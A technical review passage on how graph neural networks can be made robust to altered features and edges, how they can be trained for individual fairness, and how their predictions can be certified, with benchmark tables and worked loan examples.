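The matrix $Q_k$ measures how far the current weight matrix is from orthonormal, and is zero when the weight matrix is orthonormal. If the weight matrix initially scales a direction by 0.5, that factor becomes 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 over three steps. GCORN first rescales the weight matrix so that the steps converge, then applies them in every forward pass during training. The steps are differentiable, so gradients can pass through them. The computation they require depends on the size of the weight matrices, not on the size of the graph.

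Abbahaddou and colleagues attacked the features of five graphs. The table shows accuracy under strong random noise and under PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradients. The two attacks have different budgets, so their figures are not comparable.

| Graph | Noise, GCN → GCORN | PGD, GCN → GCORN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.7 → 57.6 | 54.1 → 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 38.2 → 57.3 | 52.3 → 65.6 |
| Pubmed | 60.1 → 65.8 | 66.1 → 72.3 |
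| Coauthor-CS | 69.9 → 81.3 | 71.3 → 79.6 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 66.4 → 67.3 | 67.5 → 68.1 |

GCORN was the most accurate of six models in 18 of 20 comparisons, which included weaker noise and Nettack. Most of the benefit does not depend on GCORN's particular way of finding an orthonormal matrix. Parseval regularisation, an older method that adds a penalty for departing from orthonormality, reached 68.6 per cent accuracy under PGD on Cora, 2.5 points below GCORN. GCORN made little difference on OGBN-Arxiv, the largest graph, where the attacks barely reduced the plain GCN's accuracy.

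These results are stronger evidence than NIFTY's noise tests because PGD searches for damaging changes. But they cover only accuracy, and orthonormal weights may not improve fairness. If a layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, its orthonormal weights preserve every difference between two people, including a difference in gender. Counterfactual fairness requires the network to remove that difference, and NIFTY's penalty encourages it to do so.

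*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2026) describes RobustCRF, which corrects a model's predictions without retraining it. It uses a conditional random field, a statistical model of outcomes that depend on one another, to make the prediction for an input agree better with those for similar inputs. RobustCRF works with any trained GNN, but it does not reduce how far the representations move.

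### Defences that distrust edges

When edges change, constraining the weights removes only one factor from the bound, which still depends on the number of layers, the size of the features and the change in $\hat{A}$. GNNGuard, which Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik introduced in 2020, instead reduces the change in $\hat{A}$. In each layer, it compares the representations of connected nodes, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and removes edges whose weight falls below a threshold.

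In the earlier averaging example, a node with one neighbour moved by 0.33 when an attacker added a neighbour with feature 1. If the new edge has a weight of 0.1, the node moves by 0.05. As with Jaccard-GCN, an attacker can respond by linking similar nodes, though this limits the damage each edge can do.

Abbahaddou and colleagues compared GNNGuard with GCORN after attacks on 10 per cent of the edges. Under Metattack, accuracy was:

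| Graph | GCN | GNNGuard | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Citeseer | 63.2 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
| Cora-ML | 73.1 | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| Pubmed | 60.7 | 84.8 | 71.8 |

Across these graphs and three attacks, GCORN had the highest accuracy of seven models in 8 of 12 comparisons, while GNNGuard did worse than a plain GCN in four. GNNGuard was the strongest defence on citation graphs in the 2026 benchmark, but that benchmark attacked single nodes that the model had classified correctly, whereas these attacks changed the whole graph. Abbahaddou and colleagues did not report an edge attack designed around GCORN, so its lead may shrink under such an attack.

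GNNGuard removes an edge when the similarity between its two nodes falls below a threshold. If Ana and Ben's similarity is just above that threshold, a tiny change in Ben's features can remove their edge and make Ana's representation jump, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant for feature changes. GNNGuard could also reduce fairness, because it would tend to give more weight to neighbours of the same gender if gender is among the features.

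Pro-GNN, which Wei Jin and colleagues developed in 2020, learns a cleaned-up graph together with the GNN's weights. According to *Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks* (Losic, 2025), it enforces properties that real graphs usually have and attacks tend to violate. The learned graph should stay close to the original, have few edges, have a simple overall structure (a low-rank adjacency matrix), and connect nodes with similar features. The last requirement has the same mathematical form as the InFoRM bias, but a fairness method with the InFoRM penalty takes the similarities as given and adjusts the outcomes, while Pro-GNN takes the features as given and adjusts the graph.

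Losic compared how well Pro-GNN and other models classify whole graphs, such as molecules, after random changes to the edges. On a set of proteins, Pro-GNN's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 73.1 per cent, and a GCN's fell from 72.1 to 67.2 per cent. Random changes are a mild test, and Pro-GNN was originally designed to classify the nodes of a single attacked graph.

Losic's method adds a topological summary of each graph, which records its connected parts and loops at different distances. Training penalizes the model when its output changes by more than a constant times the change in this summary. In principle this is a Lipschitz condition for edges, but the published algorithm does not enforce it for the GNN. During training, the GNN receives the same edges for both versions of a graph, and only the summary changes. During testing, the GNN receives the altered edges, but the summary still comes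 from the clean graph. So the reported result that accuracy on a Reddit dataset did not fall is weak evidence of robustness.

### Training on perturbed graphs

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by carrying them out during training. For features, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X + \Delta, A)\big)$$

In adversarial training, the inner step searches for the change $\Delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed data. Training with random perturbations draws $\Delta$ at random instead of searching for it, which takes less compute.

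Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, perturb the hidden representations instead of the input. They justify this with simple algebra. Before the nonlinearity, changing the features or edges of a layer gives

$$\hat{A}(X + \Delta_X)W = \hat{A}XW + \hat{A}\Delta_X W, \qquad (\hat{A} + \Delta_A)XW = \hat{A}XW + \Delta_A XW$$

Changing a graph's features or edges can change the hidden representations that a graph neural network computes. The training method PerturbEmbedding adds such a change directly to the hidden representation. It either draws the change at random or trains a second network to produce one that raises the loss.

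Algebraically, every change to the input of one layer corresponds to some change in the hidden representation. This does not prove that training a GNN on arbitrary hidden changes prepares it for the particular ones that edge changes cause. A changed edge also adds new error in every layer, whereas for GCNs, Yang and colleagues perturbed only the first layer's output.

PerturbEmbedding was about as accurate on unperturbed graphs with random noise as with a trained attacker. The random version was more accurate in 11 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the adversarial version in the other 10. For a GCN on Cora, accuracy was 87.3 per cent with ordinary training, 88.1 with random noise and 87.8 with the adversarial version. These gains show that noise can help a model generalise, but accuracy on unperturbed graphs does not measure robustness.

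To test robustness, Yang and colleagues added random edges to Citeseer and to Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, increasing the number in steps up to 30 per cent. Training with random perturbations helped throughout, and PerturbEmbedding did best. They also ran the Metattack and PGD attacks with 5 per cent of the edges changed. Robustness to random edges is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate ones, since an attacker chooses the most harmful edges available.

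Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean data. In the same study, an older method that trains on attacked edges reduced a GCN's accuracy from 50.7 to 39.0 per cent on the Squirrel graph, though it raised accuracy slightly on Cora. Losic cites later work that found flaws in early evaluations of adversarial training for GNNs and concluded that it can be among the best defences against changed edges when done properly.

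The type of change used in training also matters. NIFTY's noisy copies and the edge perturbations that Yang and colleagues tested only remove edges, whereas attackers mostly add them. This may help explain why NIFTY became less fair when Hussain and colleagues added edges.

### Which tests each method has faced

The table lists the tests in the studies discussed so far. Only NIFTY was tested in all three ways, and its test on features used nothing stronger than random noise. Only JacoLip's experiments measured individual fairness by comparing similar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed special attacks for defences including GNNGuard and Pro-GNN.

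| Method | Fairness | Changed features | Changed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | flipped attributes, group gaps | random noise only | link injection (Hussain and colleagues) |
| JacoLip | ranking of similar nodes | none | none |
| GCORN | none | noise, PGD, Nettack | general attacks, including Metattack |
| GNNGuard | none | none | general and specially designed attacks |
| Pro-GNN | none | none | random changes, specially designed attacks |
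| PerturbEmbedding | none | none | random additions, Metattack, PGD |

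## Which training methods make similar nodes receive similar outcomes?

InFoRM, REDRESS, GFairHint, GUIDE, SaGIF and FairExpand all train a model using a similarity matrix. Some penalise differences in output between similar nodes, and others give the GNN extra inputs that describe which nodes are similar. Most improve the fairness measure they target but often reduce accuracy somewhat. None limits how unfair the model can become if an edge changes after training.

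### InFoRM

Kang and colleagues reduce the InFoRM bias, $\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y)$, in one of three places: the input graph, the model or the finished results. To correct the input graph, InFoRM looks for an adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}$ that stays close to the original but leads to less biased outcomes:

$$\min_{\tilde{A}}\; \|\tilde{A} - A\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y = \arg\min_Y\, \ell(\tilde{A}, Y)$$

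Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ is the weight on fairness. InFoRM alternates between computing the outcomes for the current matrix and adjusting the matrix along the gradient. FATE, the fairness attack described earlier, has the same two-level structure but searches for edges that increase the bias.

InFoRM corrects the model by adding the bias to the loss with weight $\alpha$, which gives the objective that He and colleagues studied. In spectral clustering, this penalty has the same effect as replacing $A$ with $A + \alpha S$, which adds a weighted edge between each pair of similar nodes. Papers on GNNs mostly use the penalty, with the network's output as $Y$.

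Correcting the results requires access to neither the graph nor the model. InFoRM takes the finished outcomes $\bar{Y}$ and minimises $\|Y - \bar{Y}\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y)$. Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations:

$$(I + \alpha L_S)\,Y^* = \bar{Y}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the scores of Ivo, Jana and Kofi from the earlier example change from 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.75, 0.57 and 0.78. The bias falls from 0.255 to 0.030, and the average score stays at 0.7. Jana's gain is offset mostly by the drop in Ivo's score, because he is the person most similar to her.

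Kang and colleagues tested InFoRM on PageRank, spectral clustering and a node-embedding method, but not on GNNs. For PageRank on five graphs, correcting the model reduced bias by 48 to 74 per cent, correcting the results reduced it by 27 to 49 per cent, and correcting the input graph reduced it by 2 to 69 per cent. Correcting the input graph was the slowest, and on a graph of astrophysicists it took over 150 times as long as correcting the model.

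They also bound how far corrected results can depart from the original ones:

$$\|Y^* - \bar{Y}\|_F \le 2\alpha\sqrt{n}\left(\|S - A\|_F + \sqrt{r}\,\sigma\right)\|\bar{Y}\|_F$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, and $r$ and $\sigma$ are the rank and largest singular value of $A$. The bound is smaller when the similarity matrix resembles the graph and when the graph has a simple structure.

For most graphs, though, this bound gives very little information. Solving the equations divides the part of $\bar{Y}$ along each eigenvector of $L_S$ by $1 + \alpha\lambda$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is never negative. The results therefore can't move further than $\|\bar{Y}\|_F$, so the bound is informative only if its factor is below 1. For the 30,000 clients in the credit defaulter graph, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.003, even if $S$ equalled $A$ and $\sqrt{r}\,\sigma$ were only 1. In the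 three-person example, with $A = S$, the bound is 6.9, but the actual movement is 0.23. The same division also gives a tighter bound, with the factor $\alpha\lambda_{\max}/(1 + \alpha\lambda_{\max})$, which limits the movement in this example to 0.89.

One step in the published proof is wrong, although the bound holds. The step requires $\|L_S\|_F \le 2\|S\|_F$, which fails, for example, when one node has similarity 1 to six others and all other pairs have similarity 0.

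### REDRESS

REDRESS, by Dong, Kang and colleagues, trains a GNN to meet their ranking definition of fairness instead of penalising differences in outcome.

For a node $i$ and two other nodes $j$ and $m$, let $\hat{s}_{ij}$ and $\hat{s}_{im}$ be the similarities of their outcomes to that of $i$. REDRESS turns the difference into a probability that $j$ ranks above $m$:

$$\hat{P}_{jm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{s}_{ij} - \hat{s}_{im})}}$$

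The target $P_{jm}$ is 1 if the similarity matrix puts $j$ closer to $i$, 0 if it puts $m$ closer and ½ if they tie. The fairness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \sum_i \sum_{j,m} \left|\Delta_{jm}\right| \left[-P_{jm}\ln \hat{P}_{jm} - (1-P_{jm})\ln(1-\hat{P}_{jm})\right]$$

where $\Delta_{jm}$ is the amount by which NDCG@k, the measure of agreement between the two rankings, would change if $j$ and $m$ swapped places. The model minimises $\mathcal{L}_c + \gamma\mathcal{L}_f$, with $\mathcal{L}_c$ the ordinary classification loss.

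Jana should rank above Kofi in similarity to Ivo. If outcome similarity is 1 minus the difference in scores, it is 0.5 for Jana and 0.9 for Kofi, so $\hat{P}$ is 0.40 where the target is 1. Training can reduce this loss either by moving Jana's score towards Ivo's or by moving Kofi's score away from Ivo's. REDRESS can therefore increase the difference in scores between two people who are somewhat similar.

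### GFairHint

REDRESS must rank nodes throughout training, which is slow on large graphs, and it learns little from yes-or-no similarities because most nodes tie. *GFairHint* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by learning similarity separately. It builds a second graph that connects each node to its ten most similar nodes, or to those that human judges consider similar. A GCN learns to predict hidden edges in this graph. It assigns probability $\sigma(v_i \cdot v_j)$ to an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, where $v_i$ is the vector it computes for node $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

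These vectors are the "fairness hints". GFairHint keeps them fixed, appends each one to the representation from an ordinary GNN, and trains two further layers to make the prediction. Training can also include the fairness loss from REDRESS.

Xu and colleagues prove that the hints meet a condition like InFoRM's, $D(v_i, v_j) \le \epsilon/S_{ij}$ with $D = 1 - \sigma(v_i \cdot v_j)$, if the GCN is nearly right about every pair. This guarantee is weak because $D$ is always below 1 and $\epsilon$ is above 0.9 in their experiments, so even very similar nodes can be almost as far apart as possible. It also covers only the hints, and nothing requires the final layers to use them.

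The table gives NDCG@10 and accuracy for a GCN, with similarity based on features.

| Graph | Ordinary training | REDRESS | GFairHint | GFairHint with REDRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBN-Arxiv | 75.0 / 70.2 | 75.3 / 68.7 | 81.9 / 70.6 | 85.5 / 69.8 |
| ACM | 33.9 / 70.8 | 34.8 / 70.2 | 35.1 / 69.7 | 38.6 / 69.8 |
| Coauthor-CS | 44.0 / 80.2 | 49.2 / 79.9 | 51.3 / 87.1 | 64.6 / 91.2 |
| Coauthor-Phy | 30.5 / 88.3 | 35.8 / 84.3 | 33.3 / 87.4 | 41.5 / 94.2 |

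The combination was the fairest on every graph. The hints alone were less reliable. On Coauthor-Phy, they made two other GNN architectures slightly less fair than ordinary training did. The large gain in accuracy on Coauthor-CS may reflect a poorly trained baseline, since the plain GCN in the JacoLip experiments reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on that graph.

Xu and colleagues also used human judgements, which are rare in this field. In a dataset of 1,994 US neighbourhoods, they counted two neighbourhoods as similar if residents had given them the same star rating for safety. The task was to predict whether a neighbourhood is violent, and consistency measured how often similar neighbourhoods got the same outcome. GFairHint raised a GCN's consistency from 54.8 to 62.8 per cent and its accuracy from 73.8 to 75.4 per cent. InFoRM reached a consistency of 56.8 per cent. With GraphSAGE, a more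 accurate GNN, GFairHint barely changed consistency and lowered accuracy from 82.2 to 80.6 per cent.

### GUIDE and the conflict with group fairness

A model can have a low total bias and still treat one demographic group much less consistently than another. Weihao Song and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022 and introduced GUIDE, which combines a penalty on the overall bias with a term that evens it out between groups. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, compared GUIDE with InFoRM and REDRESS. For groups with biases $B_1, \dots, B_m$, they measure the disparity as

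$$\mathrm{GDIF} = \sum_{i<j} \max\left(\frac{B_i}{B_j}, \frac{B_j}{B_i}\right)$$

With two groups, a value of 1 means that bias is equal for both. On the Pokec-n social network, a plain GNN had a value of 2.32, so its bias was more than twice as high for users from one region as for the others. GUIDE reduced the value to 1.11, but AUROC fell from 67.6 to 60.4.

The next table shows two of the benchmark's seven graphs. Bias here is the similarity-weighted sum of unsquared differences, and the parity gap is in percentage points.

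| Graph and training | AUROC | NDCG@10 | Bias | GDIF | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, ordinary | 69.7 | 31.4 | 3,600 | 1.26 | 33.0 |
| German credit, InFoRM | 63.6 | 35.9 | 200 | 1.37 | 34.2 |
| German credit, REDRESS | 63.8 | 42.8 | 7,000 | 1.40 | 42.3 |
| German credit, GUIDE | 65.6 | 32.7 | 6,400 | 1.12 | 39.2 |
| Bail, ordinary | 82.5 | 15.3 | 12,000,000 | 1.13 | 8.6 |
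| Bail, InFoRM | 79.7 | 19.8 | 4,700 | 1.13 | 7.6 |
| Bail, REDRESS | 69.5 | 25.3 | 26,000 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| Bail, GUIDE | 75.1 | 21.5 | 110,000 | 1.04 | 4.6 |

Each method did best on the measure it targets. On German credit, GUIDE made the groups more equal but increased the total bias. This can happen because group equality is measured as a ratio, which also improves when the better-treated group fares worse. REDRESS produced the best rankings on that dataset but nearly doubled the total bias.

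On German credit, all three methods widened the parity gap, although InFoRM's increase was smaller than the variation between runs. On the bail graph, all three narrowed it. On the credit defaulter graph, the gap rose from 21 to 26 points under InFoRM and fell to 11 under REDRESS.

Training for individual fairness can either conflict with parity between groups or improve it. Suppose a bank's similarity matrix compares only incomes, and 60 of 100 men but only 40 of 100 women have a high income. A model that approves exactly those with a high income treats similar people alike but has a parity gap of 20 points. The bank can close the gap only by ignoring income or by treating equally paid men and women differently, which violates individual fairness. But if men and women have the same incomes and the model scores women lower, bringing similar people's scores together also narrows the gap.

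The conflict in the first case depends on the matrix. If the bank considers women underpaid, it can count a woman as similar to a man who earns somewhat more. Approving both then satisfies individual fairness. This fits Binns's view that the two kinds of fairness do not fundamentally conflict.

GUIDE doesn't resolve the conflict, because it equalises consistency rather than approval rates. If men's scores run from 0.7 to 0.9 and women's from 0.1 to 0.3 in the same pattern, both groups are equally consistent, but a bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves only men.

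### SaGIF

SaGIF (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, measures the similarity of nodes using both their features and the graph structure. Besides the combined matrix described earlier, it offers a second measure that compresses each node's shortest-path distances to all other nodes into a short vector, appends this vector to the node's features, and compares the results by cosine similarity.

SaGIF then connects each node to its most similar nodes in a new graph and computes the first few eigenvectors of that graph's Laplacian. A node's entries in these eigenvectors form its starting similarity vector $p_u^0$. Two GNNs run side by side on the original graph:

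$$p_u^{l} = f_s\big(p_u^{l-1}, \{p_v^{l-1}\}\big), \qquad h_u^{l} = f_m\big([h_u^{l-1}, p_u^{l-1}], \{[h_v^{l-1}, p_v^{l-1}]\}\big)$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. The similarity vectors thus feed into the main representations $h$ at every layer, and the classifier receives both. A penalty keeps the cosine similarities between the final similarity vectors close to the entries of the matrix.

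The gains over REDRESS are small for a GCN, as these NDCG@10 scores show:

| Graph | Ordinary | InFoRM | REDRESS | SaGIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
| Citeseer | 66.0 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| Pubmed | 36.4 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| ACM | 33.3 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Coauthor-CS | 45.6 | 51.4 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Coauthor-Phy | 32.5 | 34.0 | 37.4 | 32.3 |

SaGIF's AUROC was at least as high as the plain GCN's on all six graphs. SaGIF did better with the simplified GCN, reaching 63.1 on ACM compared with 59.7 for REDRESS, though it still trailed REDRESS on Pubmed and Coauthor-Phy. For a GCN on Coauthor-CS, switching between the two similarity measures changed the score by almost four points, far more than the difference between SaGIF and REDRESS. Zhu and colleagues did not compare SaGIF with GFairHint or GUIDE.

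SaGIF's penalty contributes little. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting vectors mattered much more, and that a heavy penalty made results worse. SaGIF therefore works mainly by giving the model more information, as GFairHint does, but nothing forces the classifier to use that information fairly.

### FairExpand

FairExpand (December 2025) is for cases where experts have assessed only a few pairs. Salganik and colleagues start with 20 or 50 known similar pairs. In each of 15 rounds, they train a GNN with the InFoRM penalty on the pairs known so far, then use a link predictor on the resulting representations to propose ten more similar pairs.

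The predictor, PULL, treats all other pairs as having unknown similarity rather than as dissimilar. Because it has so few examples, it tends to propose pairs among nodes that already appear in the known pairs. FairExpand therefore takes eight of the ten new pairs from PULL and selects the other two at random, so that the penalty also applies to other parts of the graph.

This table gives F1 and the InFoRM bias on the test nodes. InFoRM uses only the pairs known at the start.

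| Graph | GCN | InFoRM | FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.78 / 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.81 / 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 10,506 | 0.38 / 906 | 0.42 / 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 / 2,094 | 0.86 / 1,526 | 0.86 / 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.85 / 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.76 / 77 |

GFairHint kept an F1 of 0.91 on Coauthor-CS, but its bias was 20 times that of the plain GCN. REDRESS lost much of its accuracy on every graph, falling to 0.32 on Coauthor-CS. Neither method was designed for such sparse information.

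Salganik and colleagues combine the two measures into a balance score, weighted 70 per cent on the share of F1 kept and 30 per cent on the share of bias removed. They report that FairExpand scores highest on five of the six graphs, but applying the formula to the averages in their table puts InFoRM ahead on three of those, Coauthor-CS, Amazon and Cora. On Amazon, for example, the formula gives 0.90 for InFoRM and 0.88 for FairExpand, while the reported scores are 0.69 and 0.73. Scoring each run before averaging could explain a small discrepancy, but is unlikely to explain one this large.

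The random pairs also make the fall in bias harder to interpret. Two random nodes are usually not similar, but the penalty still pulls their representations together. This can lower both bias and accuracy by making all representations more alike. On Coauthor-CS, adding the random pairs reduced the bias from 5,141 to 2,780 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.78.

### What happens when an edge changes

The experiments on GFairHint, SaGIF and FairExpand use unaltered graphs, as does Dong and colleagues' benchmark of InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE. The FATE experiments did test InFoRM-GNN with altered edges, but they trained it on the altered graph, so it could adjust to the new edges in a way it couldn't if the edges changed after training.

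In the earlier example, a GCN gives Fay and Gus, the only similar pair, the same output of 0.05, just above the bank's threshold of zero. The InFoRM penalty is therefore zero and has no effect on the weights, however large $\alpha$ is. If Fay then co-signs a loan with Ike, whose score is −1 and who has no other edges, her output falls to −0.37 while Gus's stays at 0.05, and the bank refuses only Fay.

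In general, with $f(A)_i$ for the outcome of node $i$ on the original graph and $f(A')_i$ for its outcome on the altered one, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|f(A')_i - f(A')_j\| \le \|f(A)_i - f(A)_j\| + \|f(A')_i - f(A)_i\| + \|f(A')_j - f(A)_j\|$$

The penalty reduces only the first term on the right, the difference between the two nodes' outputs on the original graph. The other two terms measure how far each node's output moves, which depends on the GNN's sensitivity. To stay fair when an edge changes, a model needs both a small difference on the original graph and a limit on how far the outputs move.

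Correcting the results is an exception, because the bank can repeat the correction whenever the outcomes change. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction narrows the difference between Fay's and Gus's scores from 0.42 to 0.14. But their scores become −0.23 and −0.09, so the bank now refuses both. The correction has made Gus's prediction less robust, because he loses his loan over an edge between two other people, one of them outside the part of the graph used for his prediction.

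A new edge also affects the extra inputs in GFairHint and SaGIF differently. GFairHint's hints stay the same if similarity depends only on features, though the rest of the representation can still change. SaGIF's similarity vectors can change too, because they pass through the original graph.

*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2025 PhD proposal, describes planned tests of GNN fairness that use perturbations preserving each node's number of neighbours. Such tests would exclude the edge between Fay and Ike because it gives Fay a second neighbour.

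## What can be proved about a prediction when the graph may have been changed?

For many individual nodes, a computer can prove that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Certificates against changed edges still have restrictions, such as a budget of a few edges, a short list of edges that the attacker may touch, or a model built for the purpose. Models that ignore edges also weaken the case for these certificates, because no edge change can affect their predictions.

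A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is safe, because a better attack might succeed. The rule that turns a margin and a Lipschitz constant into a safe radius can provide such a proof, but its bound was too loose to prove anything for the edge between Ana and Dev. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide certification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any allowed change alters a prediction, while a conservative method may give no answer even when the prediction is safe.

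### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, a conservative method, replaces a trained model with a vote over noisy copies of its input. Suppose a bank wants to certify Ana's loan approval against changes in its clients' features. It proceeds as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature and run the GNN on the result.
2. Repeat this many times and count how often each class comes up for Ana.
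3. Predict the most frequent class.
4. Compute a safe radius from the frequencies.

If the most frequent class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the vote cannot change as long as the features move by a Euclidean distance of less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the GNN approves Ana in 90 per cent of the noisy copies and refuses her in the other 10 per cent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. If a credit score is the only feature of each of the four applicants, Ben's score alone could change by almost 0.64, or all four scores by almost 0.32 each, and the vote would still approve Ana.

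The proof considers the worst possible model. A change $\delta$ in the features shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the bank knows only that the model approves Ana in 90 per cent of the original cloud. Approvals fall most if the model's refusals all lie beyond a flat boundary on the side the cloud moves towards. The share of approvals then becomes $\Phi(1.28 - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which is 75 per cent after a shift of 0.3 and 50 per cent after a shift of 0.64. Any other model that starts at 90 per cent keeps at least as many approvals. Because the worst model could exist, no larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

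The formula is a version of the earlier rule that a margin must exceed $2K\varepsilon$. Cohen and colleagues note that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for each class has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the model's weight matrices or number of layers. Smoothing therefore avoids the slack that comes from multiplying the norms of a GCN's layers.

In practice the bank cannot compute the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound for $p_A$. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty, and more samples make it stronger. If the GNN approves Ana in 900 of 1,000 copies and the bank wants 99.9 per cent confidence, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.55. Even if the GNN approved her in all 1,000 copies, the radius would be only about 1.2.

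More noise gives larger radii but makes the model less accurate. On the image collection ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67 per cent accuracy on unaltered images with $\sigma = 0.25$, and could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44 per cent, and 12 per cent had a certified correct answer within a radius of 3. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so the bank would have to run its GNN on many noisy copies for every decision.

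### Why edges need two noise rates

Gaussian noise doesn't suit edges, which are either present or absent. Flipping each possible edge with some small probability does suit them, but most real graphs are so sparse that the random new edges would outnumber the original ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes with about six neighbours each. A flip probability of 1 per cent would give each node about 28 random new neighbours.

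They therefore delete existing edges with probability $p_-$ and add missing ones with a much lower probability $p_+$. With $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.0002$, for example, a typical node in Cora-ML would on average keep 2.4 of its six neighbours and gain about 0.6 new ones. The same scheme works for features that record whether a word occurs in a paper, since most papers contain few of the possible words.

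The certificate again comes from the worst possible model. Suppose the GNN gives the same class in 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a graph, and an attacker then adds one edge. The copies of the original graph almost never contain that edge, so the bank knows almost nothing about how the GNN behaves when it is there. After the attack, the noise removes the edge in 60 per cent of copies. In the worst case, the GNN gives the old class in only 99 per cent of those copies and in none of the others. That is 59 per cent of all copies, so the majority vote stays the same. With two added edges, only 36 per cent of copies contain neither, which is less than half, so the certificate fails.

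Deleted edges are easier to certify against than added ones. Noise at these rates often removes existing edges, so the vote already reflects how the GNN behaves without them. With the same rates and 99 per cent majority, the calculation covers seven deletions but only one addition. But most attacks mainly add edges. To cover ten additions with that majority, $p_-$ would have to exceed 93 per cent, which would leave a typical node in Cora-ML with less than half a neighbour from the original graph.

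For a larger budget, the calculation groups the noisy copies by how many of the attacked positions the noise has flipped. With $r$ attacked positions there are $r + 1$ groups, regardless of the graph's size. In earlier methods the number of groups could grow with the square of the input size, which is the fourth power of the number of nodes for an adjacency matrix. The method of Bojchevski and colleagues works with any GNN because it uses only the model's outputs, and its budget covers edges anywhere in the graph.

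Training can make smoothing more effective. Abbahaddou applied this kind of smoothing to feature changes on Cora and found that GCORN, the GCN with nearly orthonormal weights, had higher certified accuracy than a plain GCN at every radius.

### Searching for a counterexample

Exact verification encodes the model and the budget as constraints, and a solver searches for an altered graph that satisfies them and changes the prediction. Any such graph is a successful attack, and the prediction is certified if the solver proves that none exists.

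Suppose a one-layer network adds Ana's credit score to those of her neighbours, and the bank approves her if the total is above zero. Her total is $1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8$. Let $b$, $c$ and $d$ be 1 if an attacker flips her edge with Ben, Carla or Dev and 0 otherwise. A successful attack must satisfy

$$1.8 - 0.8b + 0.2c - 1.0d \le 0, \qquad b + c + d \le \Delta$$

With a budget of $\Delta = 1$, the lowest possible total is 0.8, so there is no solution and the approval is safe. With $\Delta = 2$, deleting the edge to Ben and adding one to Dev brings the total to zero, and the bank refuses Ana.

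A real GNN has many features and several layers, and every ReLU adds a choice between two cases. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a tool that generates such constraints automatically and passes them to a commercial solver. GNNev covers changed features, added edges and deleted edges. It handles networks that combine neighbours by sum, maximum or mean, whereas earlier exact tools handled only sums.

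To save time, GNNev starts with the constraints for the last layer only and allows the earlier layers' outputs to take any value within precomputed ranges. If no attack exists under these looser constraints, none exists in the real network, and the search can stop. Otherwise GNNev adds the constraints for the preceding layer, which involve more neighbours, and searches again.

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with an older tool, SCIP-MPNN, on three-layer networks with sum aggregation, testing every node in Cora and allowing two edge deletions. GNNev took an average of 5 seconds per node and SCIP-MPNN took 14. In this comparison, both tools checked only whether an attack could raise the score of one rival class above that of the predicted class, which is easier than ruling out every rival.

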